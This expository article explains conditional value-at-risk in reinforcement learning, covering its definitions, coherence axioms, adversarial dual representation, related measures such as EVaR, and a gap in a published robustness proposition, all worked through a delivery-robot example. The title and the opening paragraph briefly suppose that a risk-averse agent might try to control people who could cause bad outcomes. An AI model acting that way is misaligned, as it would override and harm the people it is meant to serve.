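# Conditional Value-at-Risk in Reinforcement Learning: Robustness to Model Error and the Incentive to Control the World

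## What does conditional value-at-risk measure?

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average of an uncertain loss over its worst outcomes, for instance the worst 5%. The measure comes from mathematical finance and has since been adopted in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from the rewards or losses that follow its actions. Researchers there use it as an objective for agents that should avoid rare disasters. Minimising CVaR also gives an agent some protection against errors in its model of the world. Such an agent might simply act more cautiously, or it might try to control whatever could produce a bad outcome, including people.

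### Losses in a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of repeated choice under uncertainty. In the version that Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, use, the world is always in one of finitely many states. The agent picks an action $a$ in state $x$, incurs a loss $C(x,a)$, and moves to a new state $x'$ with probability $P(x'|x,a)$. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions, either from the current state alone or from everything that has happened so far. One run of a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions $x_0, a_0, x_1, a_1, \ldots$, with total loss

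$$Z = \sum_{t} \gamma^t C(x_t, a_t).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later losses count for less. Since the transitions are random, $Z$ is random too, and the same policy can produce a small loss on one run and a ruinous loss on the next. To compare two policies, the agent has to compare their loss distributions, so it needs a way to summarize each distribution as a single number.

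The usual number is the mean. Take a delivery robot that crosses a warehouse by a fast route. On 90% of trips nothing goes wrong (loss 0), on 8% the robot gets stuck and somebody has to fetch it (loss 10), and on 2% it drives off a loading dock (loss 100). The mean loss is

$$0.90 \times 0 + 0.08 \times 10 + 0.02 \times 100 = 2.8.$$

Suppose a slow route has a loss of exactly 4 on every trip. An agent that minimises the mean loss takes the fast route, whose mean is 2.8. That mean doesn't show the effect of the loading dock, because a robot that lost 2.8 on every trip would have the same mean.

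The mean weights each outcome only by its likelihood, so the policy with the best mean can still be catastrophic on some trajectories, as Godbout and Durand (2025) point out in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. Their example is planning a surgical path to an organ, where a short path may run too close to an artery. Rockafellar (2007) says in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty* that the mean is a sensible guide when good and bad outcomes have time to average out, but a poor one when the serious risks lie in the short run. The opposite extreme is to score a policy by its worst possible outcome. That gives the fast route a score of 100 whether the fall happens on 2% of trips or on one in a billion, and in many problems no available choice would look acceptable.

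### VaR, CVaR and the share of outcomes that counts

CVaR sits between those extremes. Its definition needs a tail fraction $\alpha$, the share of worst outcomes that counts, and it builds on an older measure, value-at-risk (VaR), which is the loss at which that worst share begins:

$$\text{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min\{z : P(Z \le z) \ge 1-\alpha\}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the robot's VaR is the smallest value that its loss does not exceed on at least 95% of trips. The loss is at most 0 on only 90% of trips and at most 10 on 98%, so VaR is 10.

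CVaR is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$. The worst 5% of the robot's trips consist of the 2% that end at the loading dock and another 3% drawn from the trips on which it gets stuck:

$$\text{CVaR}_{0.05}(Z) = \frac{0.02 \times 100 + 0.03 \times 10}{0.05} = 46.$$

The slow route has a CVaR of 4, so an agent that minimises CVaR at this level takes the slow route.

The calculation used only 3 of the 8 percentage points at loss 10 because, as Rockafellar explains, the correct definition of CVaR includes just enough of the probability at VaR to bring the total up to $\alpha$. Many texts describe CVaR as the average loss given that the loss is at least VaR, which is right for continuous distributions but fails when a lump of probability sits exactly at VaR. Here the average is 28 over all trips with loss 10 or more and 100 over trips with loss strictly above 10, and neither is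 the average of the worst 5%.

If the loss from the fall is 1,000,000 instead of 100, CVaR rises to 400,006 but VaR stays at 10, because VaR marks only where the tail starts.

The choice of $\alpha$ moves the robot's score a long way:

| Tail fraction α | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 5.6 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 28 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 46 |
| 0.02 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 |

At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR includes every outcome and equals the ordinary mean, 2.8. As $\alpha$ shrinks towards 0, CVaR rises to the worst case. For this robot, it gets there at $\alpha = 0.02$, because at or below that level the tail contains only falls. The two routes tie at $\alpha = 0.7$, and the agent prefers the slow one below that.

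Notation varies between authors, which makes results easy to misread. Here $Z$ is always a loss and $\alpha$ the tail fraction. Rockafellar uses $\alpha$ for the confidence level, so his 0.95 is a tail fraction of 0.05. Recent work on reinforcement learning for control, such as *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (2025), writes the confidence level as $\beta$. Chow and colleagues use losses and a tail fraction, but their printed formula for VaR has $\alpha$ where $1-\alpha$ would match their description. Other authors start from rewards, so the bad tail is the lower one and the agent maximises CVaR. Hau, Delage and colleagues do this in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023), and note that the formulations lead to the same preferences once the signs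 and levels match. CVaR is also called expected shortfall, average value-at-risk, mean excess loss and tail VaR.

### A formula that finds the tail by itself

The definition above seems to require finding VaR first and then averaging beyond it. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way to skip the first step:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{w} \left\{ w + \frac{1}{\alpha} E\big[(Z-w)^+\big] \right\}.$$

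The expression $(Z-w)^+$ is the amount by which the loss exceeds $w$, or 0 if it does not.

We can see why this works by treating $w$ as money that the robot's owner sets aside in advance. The owner pays $w$ whatever happens. If the loss is larger than $w$, the owner must cover each missing unit at the penalty price $1/\alpha$, which is 20 when $\alpha = 0.05$. Adding one unit to the reserve costs 1 for certain and saves $1/\alpha$ whenever the loss exceeds the reserve, an average saving of $P(Z>w)/\alpha$. Adding to the reserve therefore lowers the expected total cost until the chance of a shortfall drops to $\alpha$ or below, at which point the reserve equals VaR. The expected total cost is then VaR plus the average excess over VaR within the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, which equals the average loss in that fraction.

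With no reserve, the owner of the robot faces an expected cost of $2.8/0.05 = 56$. Between 0 and 10 the chance of a shortfall is 0.10, so each unit in reserve costs 1 and saves 2, and the total falls to

$$10 + \frac{0.02 \times 90}{0.05} = 46.$$

Beyond 10 only the falls remain, with probability 0.02. Each further unit saves just 0.4, and the total climbs again, reaching 100 at $w = 100$. The minimum is 46, at $w = 10$. The formula has delivered CVaR as its value and VaR as the place where it attains that value. (If several values of $w$ tie, VaR is the smallest of them.)

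Rockafellar and Uryasev proved this for losses with continuous distributions, so their proof doesn't cover the robot. Their follow-up, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the theory to discrete losses, such as those from scenarios and finite samples.

The expression in braces is convex in $w$, so it has no false minima for a search to get stuck in, whereas VaR computed from scenarios can have many local minima as the decision varies. The agent can also estimate the expectation from samples, without a formula for the distribution. With $q$ simulated losses $z_1, \ldots, z_q$, it minimises $w + \frac{1}{q\alpha}\sum_k (z_k - w)^+$. Because the formula is itself a minimisation, an agent looking for the decision with the lowest CVaR can search over decisions and $w$ at the same time. When the loss is convex in the decision, as it is for a portfolio of assets,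 this joint search is a convex problem, and with sampled losses Rockafellar and Uryasev reduced it to linear programming.

### Four axioms

An average over a tail is only one of many conceivable ways to score a loss. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that any reasonable measure should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. Writing $\rho(Z)$ for the score of loss $Z$, they are:

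- Monotonicity: if $Z \le Z'$ in every outcome, then $\rho(Z) \le \rho(Z')$. A loss that is never larger cannot be riskier.
- Translation invariance: $\rho(Z + c) = \rho(Z) + c$ for any constant $c$. A certain extra loss raises the score by exactly its own amount.
- Positive homogeneity: $\rho(\lambda Z) = \lambda\rho(Z)$ for $\lambda > 0$. Doubling every loss doubles the score, and a change of currency changes nothing else.
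- Subadditivity: $\rho(Z + Z') \le \rho(Z) + \rho(Z')$. Holding two risks together is no worse than the sum of the two held apart.

CVaR satisfies all four. VaR fails the last one, as an example with two independent loans shows. Each loan loses 100 with probability 0.04 and otherwise loses nothing. At $\alpha = 0.05$, each loan alone has a VaR of 0, since it is safe 96% of the time. Both are safe only $0.96^2 = 92.16\%$ of the time, which is less than 95%, so the VaR of the pair is 100. A bank could thus reduce its measured risk from 100 to 0 by booking the loans in separate departments. An investor minimizing VaR would also prefer to put everything into one loan (VaR 0) rather than half into each (VaR 50). CVaR is 80 for each loan alone, 103.2 for the pair, and 51.6 for the half-and-half portfolio, so it correctly ranks the diversified portfolio as less risky than a single loan.

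Some theorists dispute these axioms. Rau-Bredow (2019), in *Bigger Is Not Always Safer*, argues against subadditivity because bank mergers can create extra risk, for example by raising what a deposit insurance scheme has to pay out. Others criticize positive homogeneity, and some replace both axioms with the weaker requirement of convexity, under which a weighted mixture of two risks scores no worse than the weighted average of their scores. The entropic risk measure, which is computed from the average of an exponential of the loss, is commonly used but does not satisfy positive homogeneity, as *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) notes.

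CVaR is also not the only coherent risk measure. The mean and the worst case are both coherent. Rockafellar shows that even picking one scenario of positive probability and ignoring all the others is coherent, though it is imprudent. The axioms rule out certain kinds of inconsistency, but they don't determine how much weight bad outcomes should get. In CVaR, $\alpha$ sets this weight and has to be chosen by someone.

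### Variance and good surprises

Long before CVaR, investors measured risk by variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and minimising it is still a popular way to choose a portfolio. On its own, variance violates all four axioms. For example, adding the same loss to every outcome leaves it unchanged, and doubling the losses quadruples it. A more serious problem is that variance counts better-than-average outcomes as risk just as much as worse-than-average ones.

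For example, a second robot that gains whatever the first one loses would break even on 90% of trips, gain 10 on 8% and gain 100 on 2%. The variance would still be 200.16, although this robot never loses anything.

Adding the mean does not fix the problem. A traditional score, the mean plus some multiple of the standard deviation (the square root of the variance), satisfies the other axioms but not monotonicity. With a multiple of 1, the lucky robot scores $-2.8 + 14.1$, about 11.3, while a robot that stays switched off scores 0, so an agent that minimised this score would keep the lucky robot switched off.

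CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ gives both robots 0, because the gains lie outside the worst 5%. So CVaR won't make an agent turn down free gains, but this agent also has no reason to pursue them. A pure CVaR objective does not count outcomes above its tail. Chow and colleagues mention a variant that combines CVaR with the mean.

If every available portfolio has normally distributed losses, CVaR is the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that minimising CVaR, VaR or variance then leads to the same portfolio, provided that $\alpha$ is at most 0.5 and that the investor's required return is a binding constraint. The choice of measure matters when the distribution is skewed, with a small chance of a very large loss, which is the case that concerns people who worry about safety.

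### From banks to reinforcement learning

At the end of the 1990s, VaR was the main tool for measuring financial risk. Heath, one of the four authors who proposed the axioms, complained that its use could discourage diversification. He made the complaint in the abstract of a seminar talk, which has the same title as their article, *Coherent Measures of Risk*. CVaR was then new, and Rockafellar and Uryasev reported that it was gaining ground in insurance but had not become a standard in finance. It had become one twenty years later, when Hau and colleagues called measures such as CVaR gold standards of banking regulation, citing the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international rules for banks.

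Work on risk in MDPs is older than CVaR. Chow and colleagues, writing in 2015, trace it back more than four decades, through objectives that used exponential utility, mean and variance, or percentiles of the loss. Researchers began using CVaR in MDPs after its advantages had become familiar from finance. Hau and colleagues list proposed uses for risk-averse reinforcement learning that include autonomous driving, drones, HIV treatment, and the timing of liver transplants.

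To apply CVaR to an MDP instead of a portfolio, the agent takes the total loss $Z$ of a whole trajectory and looks for the policy that minimises $\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)$. This is called static CVaR because the agent applies the measure once, to the final total, rather than at each step. The delivery robot, for example, would judge a route by the worst 5% of complete trips. Chow and colleagues gave a reason to minimise static CVaR besides risk aversion, by proving that a policy's static CVaR equals its expected loss when an adversary distorts the transition probabilities within a fixed budget.

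## Why does the average of the worst outcomes equal an expectation under a hostile model?

The theorem of Chow and colleagues about trajectories has a simpler counterpart for a single random loss. Suppose an adversary can alter the agent's nominal model, which is the agent's own estimate $P$ of how likely each outcome is. The adversary multiplies the probability of each outcome by a weight $\xi$. The weights must lie between 0 and $1/\alpha$, and they must average 1 under $P$, so that the new probabilities still add up to 1. Within these rules the adversary makes the expected loss as large as it can, and the largest value it can reach is CVaR:

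$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{\xi}\big\{E[\xi Z] \;:\; 0 \le \xi \le 1/\alpha,\; E[\xi] = 1\big\}.$$

This is the dual representation of CVaR. The set of reweightings open to the adversary is the risk envelope.

To average over the worst 5% of trips, we drop the other 95% and multiply the probability of each remaining trip by 20. This is one of the permitted reweightings, and none of the others gives a worse average, so the average of the worst outcomes equals the expectation under the hostile model.

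### Filling the worst outcomes first

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the maximum weight on any outcome of the delivery robot's fast route is 20. If the adversary has left some probability on trips where the robot gets stuck while the weight on falls is still below 20, it can raise the expected loss by $0.01 \times (100 - 10) = 0.9$ by moving 0.01 of probability from the stuck trips to the falls. The adversary therefore does best by raising the weight on the worst outcome to the cap, then the weight on the next worst, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

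| Outcome | Loss | Nominal probability | Weight ξ | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | 100 | 0.02 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Stuck | 10 | 0.08 | 7.5 | 0.60 |
| No trouble | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

At full weight, the stuck trips would have a total probability of 1.6, but only 0.60 is left after the falls, so the adversary can raise their weight only to 7.5. The expected loss is then $0.40 \times 100 + 0.60 \times 10 = 46$, which equals the tail average. On the slow route, every trip loses 4, so the expected loss stays at 4 however the adversary reweights the trips.

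Ang, Sun and Yao (2015), in *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures*, prove the general result in two steps. Take any permitted $\xi$ and any number $w$. Because the weights average 1,

$$E[\xi Z] = w + E[\xi(Z-w)] \le w + E[\xi (Z-w)^+] \le w + \frac{1}{\alpha}E[(Z-w)^+].$$

The first inequality drops the outcomes where $Z - w$ is negative, and the second replaces each weight by its cap. The right-hand side is the expression that Rockafellar and Uryasev minimised over $w$ to get CVaR, so no permitted reweighting gives an expectation greater than CVaR.

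The following reweighting attains the bound. Let $w$ be VaR, and set $\xi = 1/\alpha$ for losses above VaR and $\xi = 0$ for losses below it. At VaR itself, choose a weight between 0 and $1/\alpha$ that makes the average weight 1. This is possible because losses above VaR have total probability at most $\alpha$, and losses at or above VaR have total probability at least $\alpha$. Both inequalities are then equalities, because the outcomes dropped in the first have zero weight, and the weight already equals the cap wherever $Z - w$ is positive.

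If the probability of an outcome exactly at VaR is zero, the adversary's distribution is the nominal one restricted to the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) bases a training method on this fact. The method uses a diffusion model, which generates whole trajectories by gradually removing noise. It steers the model towards trajectories with low rewards and trains the agent on them.

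### Every coherent measure has an adversary

Other envelopes give other risk measures. Let $\mathcal{Q}$ be any set of probability distributions over the outcomes, and score a loss by its worst expectation:

$$\rho(Z) = \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} E_Q[Z].$$

This score satisfies all four axioms of coherence. Monotonicity, translation invariance and positive homogeneity hold because they hold for the expectation under each $Q$. For subadditivity, compare one adversary who faces $Z + Z'$ with two who face $Z$ and $Z'$ separately. The single adversary has to choose one distribution for both losses. The other two can each choose the worst distribution for their own loss, so the sum of their scores is at least the single adversary's score.

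Conversely, the representation theorem states that every coherent risk measure is a worst-case expectation over some set of distributions. With finitely many outcomes, this holds without further conditions. Subadditivity and positive homogeneity make $\rho$ convex, so for any loss $Z$ there is a linear function $\ell$ that equals $\rho$ at $Z$ and never exceeds it elsewhere. A linear function of the losses is a weighted sum of them. No weight can be negative, because monotonicity gives $\ell(Y) \le \rho(Y) \le 0$ whenever $Y$ contains no positive loss. The weights sum to 1, because translation invariance gives $\ell(1) \le \rho(1) = 1$ and $\ell(-1) \le \rho(-1) = -1$. They are therefore probabilities, and the expected loss under them is $\rho(Z)$. The envelope is the set of all distributions whose expected loss never exceeds $\rho$.

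The finite version of the theorem is older than its use in finance. In *Convex Risk Measures*, Föllmer and Knispel trace it to Huber's work on robust statistics, where coherent measures appear as "upper expectations". *On the Convergence and Optimality of Policy Gradient for Markov Coherent Risk* (2021) applies the theorem to reinforcement learning, also with finitely many outcomes.

With infinitely many outcomes, the theorem also needs a form of continuity. For bounded losses and a risk measure that ignores events of probability zero, Föllmer and Knispel give this condition as the Fatou property, which means that if bounded losses $Z_n$ converge to $Z$, then $\rho(Z) \le \liminf \rho(Z_n)$. Without it, the adversary may need set functions that are only finitely additive and so are not probability distributions. Ang and colleagues state the theorem for losses with finite variance and add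 that the envelope is unique if it must be closed and convex. VaR has no envelope, because any worst-case expectation is subadditive and VaR is not.

### Caps, divergence balls and the worst case

The mean has the smallest envelope, which contains only $P$. The pure worst case has the largest, which contains every distribution that gives probability zero to all events that have probability zero under $P$. CVaR's envelope lies between them and contains every distribution $Q$ whose likelihood ratio $Q/P$ is at most $1/\alpha$.

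Ahmadi-Javid (2012), in *Entropic Value-at-Risk*, proposed another coherent measure in this range. Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

$$\text{EVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \sup\big\{E_Q[Z] : \text{KL}(Q\|P) \le -\ln\alpha\big\}, \qquad \text{KL}(Q\|P) = E_Q\Big[\ln\frac{Q}{P}\Big].$$

The KL divergence is the average, under $Q$, of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The CVaR adversary must keep that logarithm at or below $-\ln\alpha$ for every outcome, while the EVaR adversary only has to keep its average at or below that limit. The EVaR adversary can therefore choose any distribution the CVaR adversary can, so EVaR is never smaller than CVaR at the same $\alpha$. Pichler and Schlotter (2018), in *Entropy Based Risk Measures*, put both into one family based on Rényi divergences, which generalise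 KL divergence with an adjustable order. EVaR has order 1 and CVaR has infinite order, with the same limit $-\ln\alpha$, and the orders in between give risk measures whose values lie between CVaR and EVaR.

EVaR also has a formula that needs no search over distributions:

$$\text{EVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \inf_{t>0} \frac{1}{t}\Big(\ln E[e^{tZ}] - \ln\alpha\Big).$$

The adversary's best response is an exponential tilt, which multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor proportional to $e^{tZ}$, with $t$ just large enough to use up the budget. For the robot at $\alpha = 0.05$, $t$ is about 0.058. The adversaries then choose these distributions:

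| Measure | No trouble | Stuck | Fall | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.900 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 2.8 |
| CVaR | 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 46 |
| EVaR | 0.116 | 0.018 | 0.865 | 86.7 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100 |

The EVaR adversary multiplies the probability of a fall by 43, more than twice the CVaR cap. It still gives trips without trouble a probability of nearly 12%, because an exponential tilt never reduces an outcome's probability to zero. Foffano and colleagues use this kind of exponential weight as a smooth substitute for CVaR's sharp cut at VaR, and tune it to stay inside CVaR's envelope.

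The same $\alpha$ can thus mean very different degrees of caution under CVaR and EVaR. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the robot's CVaR is 5.6 and its EVaR is about 34. Both reach 100 once $\alpha$ falls to 0.02, the nominal probability of the worst outcome.

None of these adversaries can put weight on an outcome that has probability zero under the nominal model, since any multiple of zero is zero. Ganguly and Křetínský (2026) demonstrated this for EVaR in *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*. When they raised the loss in a disaster of nominal probability zero from 50 to 1,000, EVaR did not change. They propose an envelope based on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move from one outcome to another, so the adversary can put weight on new outcomes. Their measure rose by 807.5 in the same test. The "worst case" in the table also ignores zero-probability outcomes, because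 it is only the worst of the outcomes that are possible under $P$.

### Exponential utility and an adversary who pays

Instead of a limit, the adversary might face a price. Suppose it can choose any distribution but pays $1/a$ for each unit of KL divergence from $P$. The agent's score is then

$$\rho_a(Z) = \sup_Q \Big\{E_Q[Z] - \frac{1}{a}\text{KL}(Q\|P)\Big\} = \frac{1}{a}\ln E[e^{aZ}],$$

which is the entropic risk measure. To see why the two sides agree, let $Q^*$ be the exponential tilt of $P$ with $t = a$. Writing out the logarithms shows that the expression in braces equals $\frac{1}{a}\ln E[e^{aZ}] - \frac{1}{a}\text{KL}(Q\|Q^*)$. A divergence is never negative and is zero when the distributions agree, so the adversary does best with $Q = Q^*$.

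Minimising $\rho_a$ gives the same choices as maximising expected utility with $u(w) = 1 - e^{-aw}$, where $w = -Z$, because both amount to minimising $E[e^{aZ}]$. This utility function has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), so adding a fixed sum to the agent's wealth only multiplies $E[e^{aZ}]$ by a constant and doesn't change any choice. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that the agent values as much as the gamble. By a theorem of de Finetti, which Föllmer and Knispel cite, only this form of expected utility and the plain mean give a certainty equivalent that is both monotone and translation invariant.

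With $a = 0.01$, the adversary raises the probability of a fall from 2% to 5.2%. The expected loss on the fast route becomes 6.06, and subtracting the divergence penalty of 1.87 gives a score of 4.19. The slow route scores 4, so the agent takes it. If every loss is halved, the slow route scores 2 and the fast route 1.69, so the agent switches to the fast route. The penalty per unit of divergence is unchanged, but the same distortion now adds less to the expected loss, so the adversary distorts the model less.

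This is why the entropic measure fails positive homogeneity. It also fails subadditivity. If two robots always have the same loss $Z$, their combined loss $2Z$ scores 13.6, while their separate scores add up to only 8.4. The measure is still convex, so it rewards diversification in the weaker sense.

Some theorists see this as a flaw in coherence rather than in exponential utility. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, object that under a coherent measure an acceptable position stays acceptable however much an investor scales it up. *Sensitivity to large losses and ρ-arbitrage* (2022) reports that economists questioned positive homogeneity from the beginning, and cites evidence that people become more risk-averse when losses are large. The objection matters for an agent whose losses could grow larger than any it has experienced,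 since CVaR ranks options with large stakes exactly as it ranks the same options scaled down.

The price and the limit are closely connected. Föllmer and Knispel show that

$$\text{EVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \inf_{a>0}\Big\{\rho_a(Z) + \frac{-\ln\alpha}{a}\Big\}.$$

EVaR thus scores each loss using an $a$ fitted to it. When the losses double, the fitted $a$ halves, which restores positive homogeneity.

Penalizing the adversary for KL divergence and limiting its total divergence lead to different choices when risks repeat. Suppose the robot makes 10,000 independent trips and the agent scores the total loss. KL divergence adds up across independent trips, so an adversary penalized for each unit of divergence distorts every trip as much as it would distort a single one. With $a = 0.01$, the fast route still scores 4.19 per trip, and the agent still avoids it. The EVaR adversary has one limit for all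 the trips together, so it can distort each trip less. Föllmer and Knispel show that the score per trip then falls towards the mean, with a gap that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ trips. For the robot at $\alpha = 0.05$, their formula gives about 3.2 per trip, and the agent takes the fast route.

The measures also differ in how they respond to extreme losses. If a fall on a single trip carries a loss of 1,000,000, CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ is only 400,006, because the adversary cannot raise the probability of a fall above 0.40. EVaR is about 866,000. The entropic measure with $a = 0.01$ gives about 999,609, because the loss is so large that the adversary gains by making the fall almost certain, even after the penalty for changing the model.

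### Does the agent believe in the adversary?

The dual representation equates two numbers for a fixed random loss. An agent can compute CVaR by averaging its worst simulated trips, without representing an adversary. If asked for a forecast, it can still put the chance of a fall at 2%.

Its choices do not fit a fixed belief in the adversary's distribution either. Suppose an insurer offers to pay 100 if the robot falls. An agent that believed falls had a 40% chance and cared only about the mean would pay up to 40 for this contract, whatever else it owned. An agent that minimises CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ will pay nothing for it if it has no robot on the fast route, because the contract is then only a gamble on a fall, and the worst 5% of outcomes are all cases in which the agent loses the premium. If the robot takes the fast route, the contract cancels the loss from falls, and the worst 5% of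 trips are all stuck trips. CVaR drops from 46 to 10 plus the premium, so the agent will pay up to 36. The adversary's distribution changes with the loss, giving falls a probability of 0 in the first case and 0.40 for the uninsured robot.

The formula can also describe an agent that does doubt its model. Föllmer and Weber connect risk measures to work by the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, who relaxed the classical axioms of rational choice. An agent that satisfies the relaxed axioms chooses as if it were maximising its worst expected utility over a set of models. An agent that trusts $P$ but dislikes bad tails can therefore rank every loss the same way as an agent that suspects that $P$ is wrong by a factor of up to $1/\alpha$, so an observer can't tell them apart from their choices alone. For both agents, if the true probabilities lie inside the envelope, the true expected loss is at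 most the computed CVaR.

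## What can the adversary change over a sequence of decisions?

The delivery robot's adversary reweighted whole trips. In an MDP, a trip is made of many transitions, and an agent's model tends to be wrong about these. For example, the wheels may slip or a corridor may be blocked more often than the model predicts. An adversary that represents model error should therefore change trajectory probabilities only by changing transition probabilities. Chow and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that the worst expected loss under such an adversary equals static CVaR if the adversary has a single budget for the whole trajectory. This is correct if the adversary can remember what has already happened, but without memory the worst expected loss can be well below CVaR.

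### One budget for the whole trajectory

Fix a policy, so that the trajectory is a random sequence $x_0, x_1, \ldots, x_T$ with transition probabilities $P_t(x_t|x_{t-1})$. At each step the adversary multiplies these probabilities by non-negative numbers $\delta_t(x_t|x_{t-1})$, chosen so that the new probabilities out of each state still add up to 1. The product of the multipliers along any trajectory may not exceed a budget $\eta \ge 1$:

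$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t(x_t|x_{t-1}) \le \eta.$$

Proposition 1 states that the largest expected loss within this budget is

$$\max_{\delta_1,\ldots,\delta_T} E_{\hat P}[Z] = \text{CVaR}_{1/\eta}(Z),$$

where $\hat P$ is the altered model. A tail fraction of 0.05 corresponds to a budget of 20. An adversary that makes one transition ten times as likely then has a factor of only 2 left for the rest of that trajectory. Chow and colleagues summarize the constraint by saying that the worst cannot happen at every step. One of the reviews that the machine-learning conference NIPS published with the paper adds a caveat, which is that a large enough budget would still allow it.

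The proof begins by writing out the expected loss under the altered model as a sum over trajectories:

$$E_{\hat P}[Z] = \sum_{x_1,\ldots,x_T} P(x_1,\ldots,x_T)\;\delta_1\delta_2\cdots\delta_T\;Z(x_1,\ldots,x_T).$$

The product of the multipliers, $\delta(x_1,\ldots,x_T)$, is a weight on the whole trajectory. It is nonnegative because every multiplier is, its average under $P$ is 1 because the altered trajectory probabilities sum to 1, and the budget keeps it at or below $\eta$. These three conditions define CVaR's risk envelope at $\alpha = 1/\eta$, so by the dual representation no permitted choice of multipliers can raise the expected loss above CVaR.

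That gives one half of the equality. The other half requires that the adversary can reach CVaR, so the worst weight in the envelope must be a product of one-step multipliers. Chow and colleagues' appendix covers this in a single line, which replaces the maximum over multipliers with a maximum over all trajectory weights between 0 and $\eta$ with average 1, without showing that every such weight can be written as such a product.

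### Two coin flips

We can test that line on a small problem. We flip a fair coin twice, and each tails costs 1. After the first flip, the process moves to the same waiting state whatever the result, and the second flip starts from there. With $\alpha = 3/4$, the budget is $4/3$.

Each of the four sequences of results has probability $1/4$. The worst three quarters are the sequences with at least one tails, so CVaR is $(2+1+1)/3 = 4/3$. To produce this number, the adversary has to give each of those three sequences probability $1/3$ and the sequence with two heads probability 0.

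The multipliers in Proposition 1 depend on the time, the current state and the next state. At the second flip the current state is the waiting state, so the adversary must use the same multipliers whether the first flip came up heads or tails. It can only pick a probability $p$ of tails for the first flip and a probability $q$ for the second. The budget means that no sequence may have probability above $1/3$:

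$$pq,\quad p(1-q),\quad (1-p)q,\quad (1-p)(1-q)\quad\text{all at most } 1/3.$$

Since $p = pq + p(1-q)$, neither $p$ nor $q$ can exceed $2/3$. If one of them is below $1/2$, the expected loss $p+q$ is below $7/6$. If both are at least $1/2$, then $q \le 1/(3p)$, and $p + 1/(3p)$ is a convex function that equals $7/6$ at both ends of the range from $1/2$ to $2/3$. So the adversary can raise the expected loss to at most $7/6$, which it can reach by setting $p = 2/3$ and leaving the second flip fair. This is less than $4/3$, so the proposition as printed fails here.

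An adversary that remembers the first flip does reach $4/3$. It multiplies the probability of tails on the first flip by $4/3$, raising it from $1/2$ to $2/3$. If tails comes up, the adversary has used its whole budget, so the second flip stays fair. If heads comes up, its probability was multiplied by $2/3$, so the adversary can still multiply by 2, which is just enough to make tails certain on the second flip. Each of the three bad sequences then has probability $1/3$.

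The same construction works in general. Let $\xi$ be any trajectory weight in the envelope, and let $h_t$ be the history up to step $t$. Set

$$\delta_t(x_t|h_{t-1}) = \frac{E[\xi\,|\,h_t]}{E[\xi\,|\,h_{t-1}]}.$$

Each numerator cancels the next denominator, so the product along a trajectory is $\xi$. The multipliers average 1 at every step, because averaging $E[\xi|h_t]$ over the next state gives $E[\xi|h_{t-1}]$. Where the denominator is 0, the trajectory already has weight 0, and the later multipliers can all be 1. Proposition 1 therefore holds if the multipliers may depend on the history, or if the state contains everything relevant about the past.

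The adversary's memory affects which decisions the agent should make. If the agent could accept a certain loss of 1.25 instead of facing the two flips, an agent that minimises CVaR would do so, because the flips have a CVaR of $4/3$. An agent that guards only against memoryless errors within the same budget would prefer the flips, because their worst expected loss under those errors is $7/6$. CVaR is still a valid upper bound on this worst expected loss, but a loose one.

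An example with 100 fair flips, again with a waiting state before each one and $\alpha = 0.1$, shows more clearly how loose the bound can get. The static CVaR of the number of tails is 58.8. An adversary without memory has a multiplicative budget of 10 to divide among the flips. It does best by making three flips certain to land tails, which uses a factor of 2 each, and applying the remaining factor of 1.25 to a fourth. The expected number of tails is then $3 + 0.625 + 96 \times 0.5$, or about 51.6, which is less than a fifth of the way from the mean of 50 to the static CVaR.

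### Published versions of the point

The closest published treatment seems to be Godbout and Durand's, which calls trajectory weights realizable if they can be written as products of one-step multipliers. These multipliers depend on the state, the action and a running risk level $y$, which starts at $\alpha$ and is multiplied by $\delta_t$ at each step. They prove that if the policy depends only on the current state, the adversary needs to remember only $y$. In the two-flip example, $y$ starts at $3/4$. After tails it rises to 1 and the adversary can change nothing, while after heads it falls to $1/2$ and the adversary can double the probability of tails. Their result can fail for policies that themselves depend on $y$, which becomes a problem when an agent tries to compute the best policy.

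This adversary already appears elsewhere in Chow and colleagues' paper, in a decomposition theorem they take from Pflug and Pichler. The theorem expresses CVaR at level $\alpha$ through the CVaR of each possible next state at level $\alpha\xi$, where $\xi$ is the multiplier on the move to that state. So the flaw is only in the statement that links CVaR to errors in a fixed transition model.

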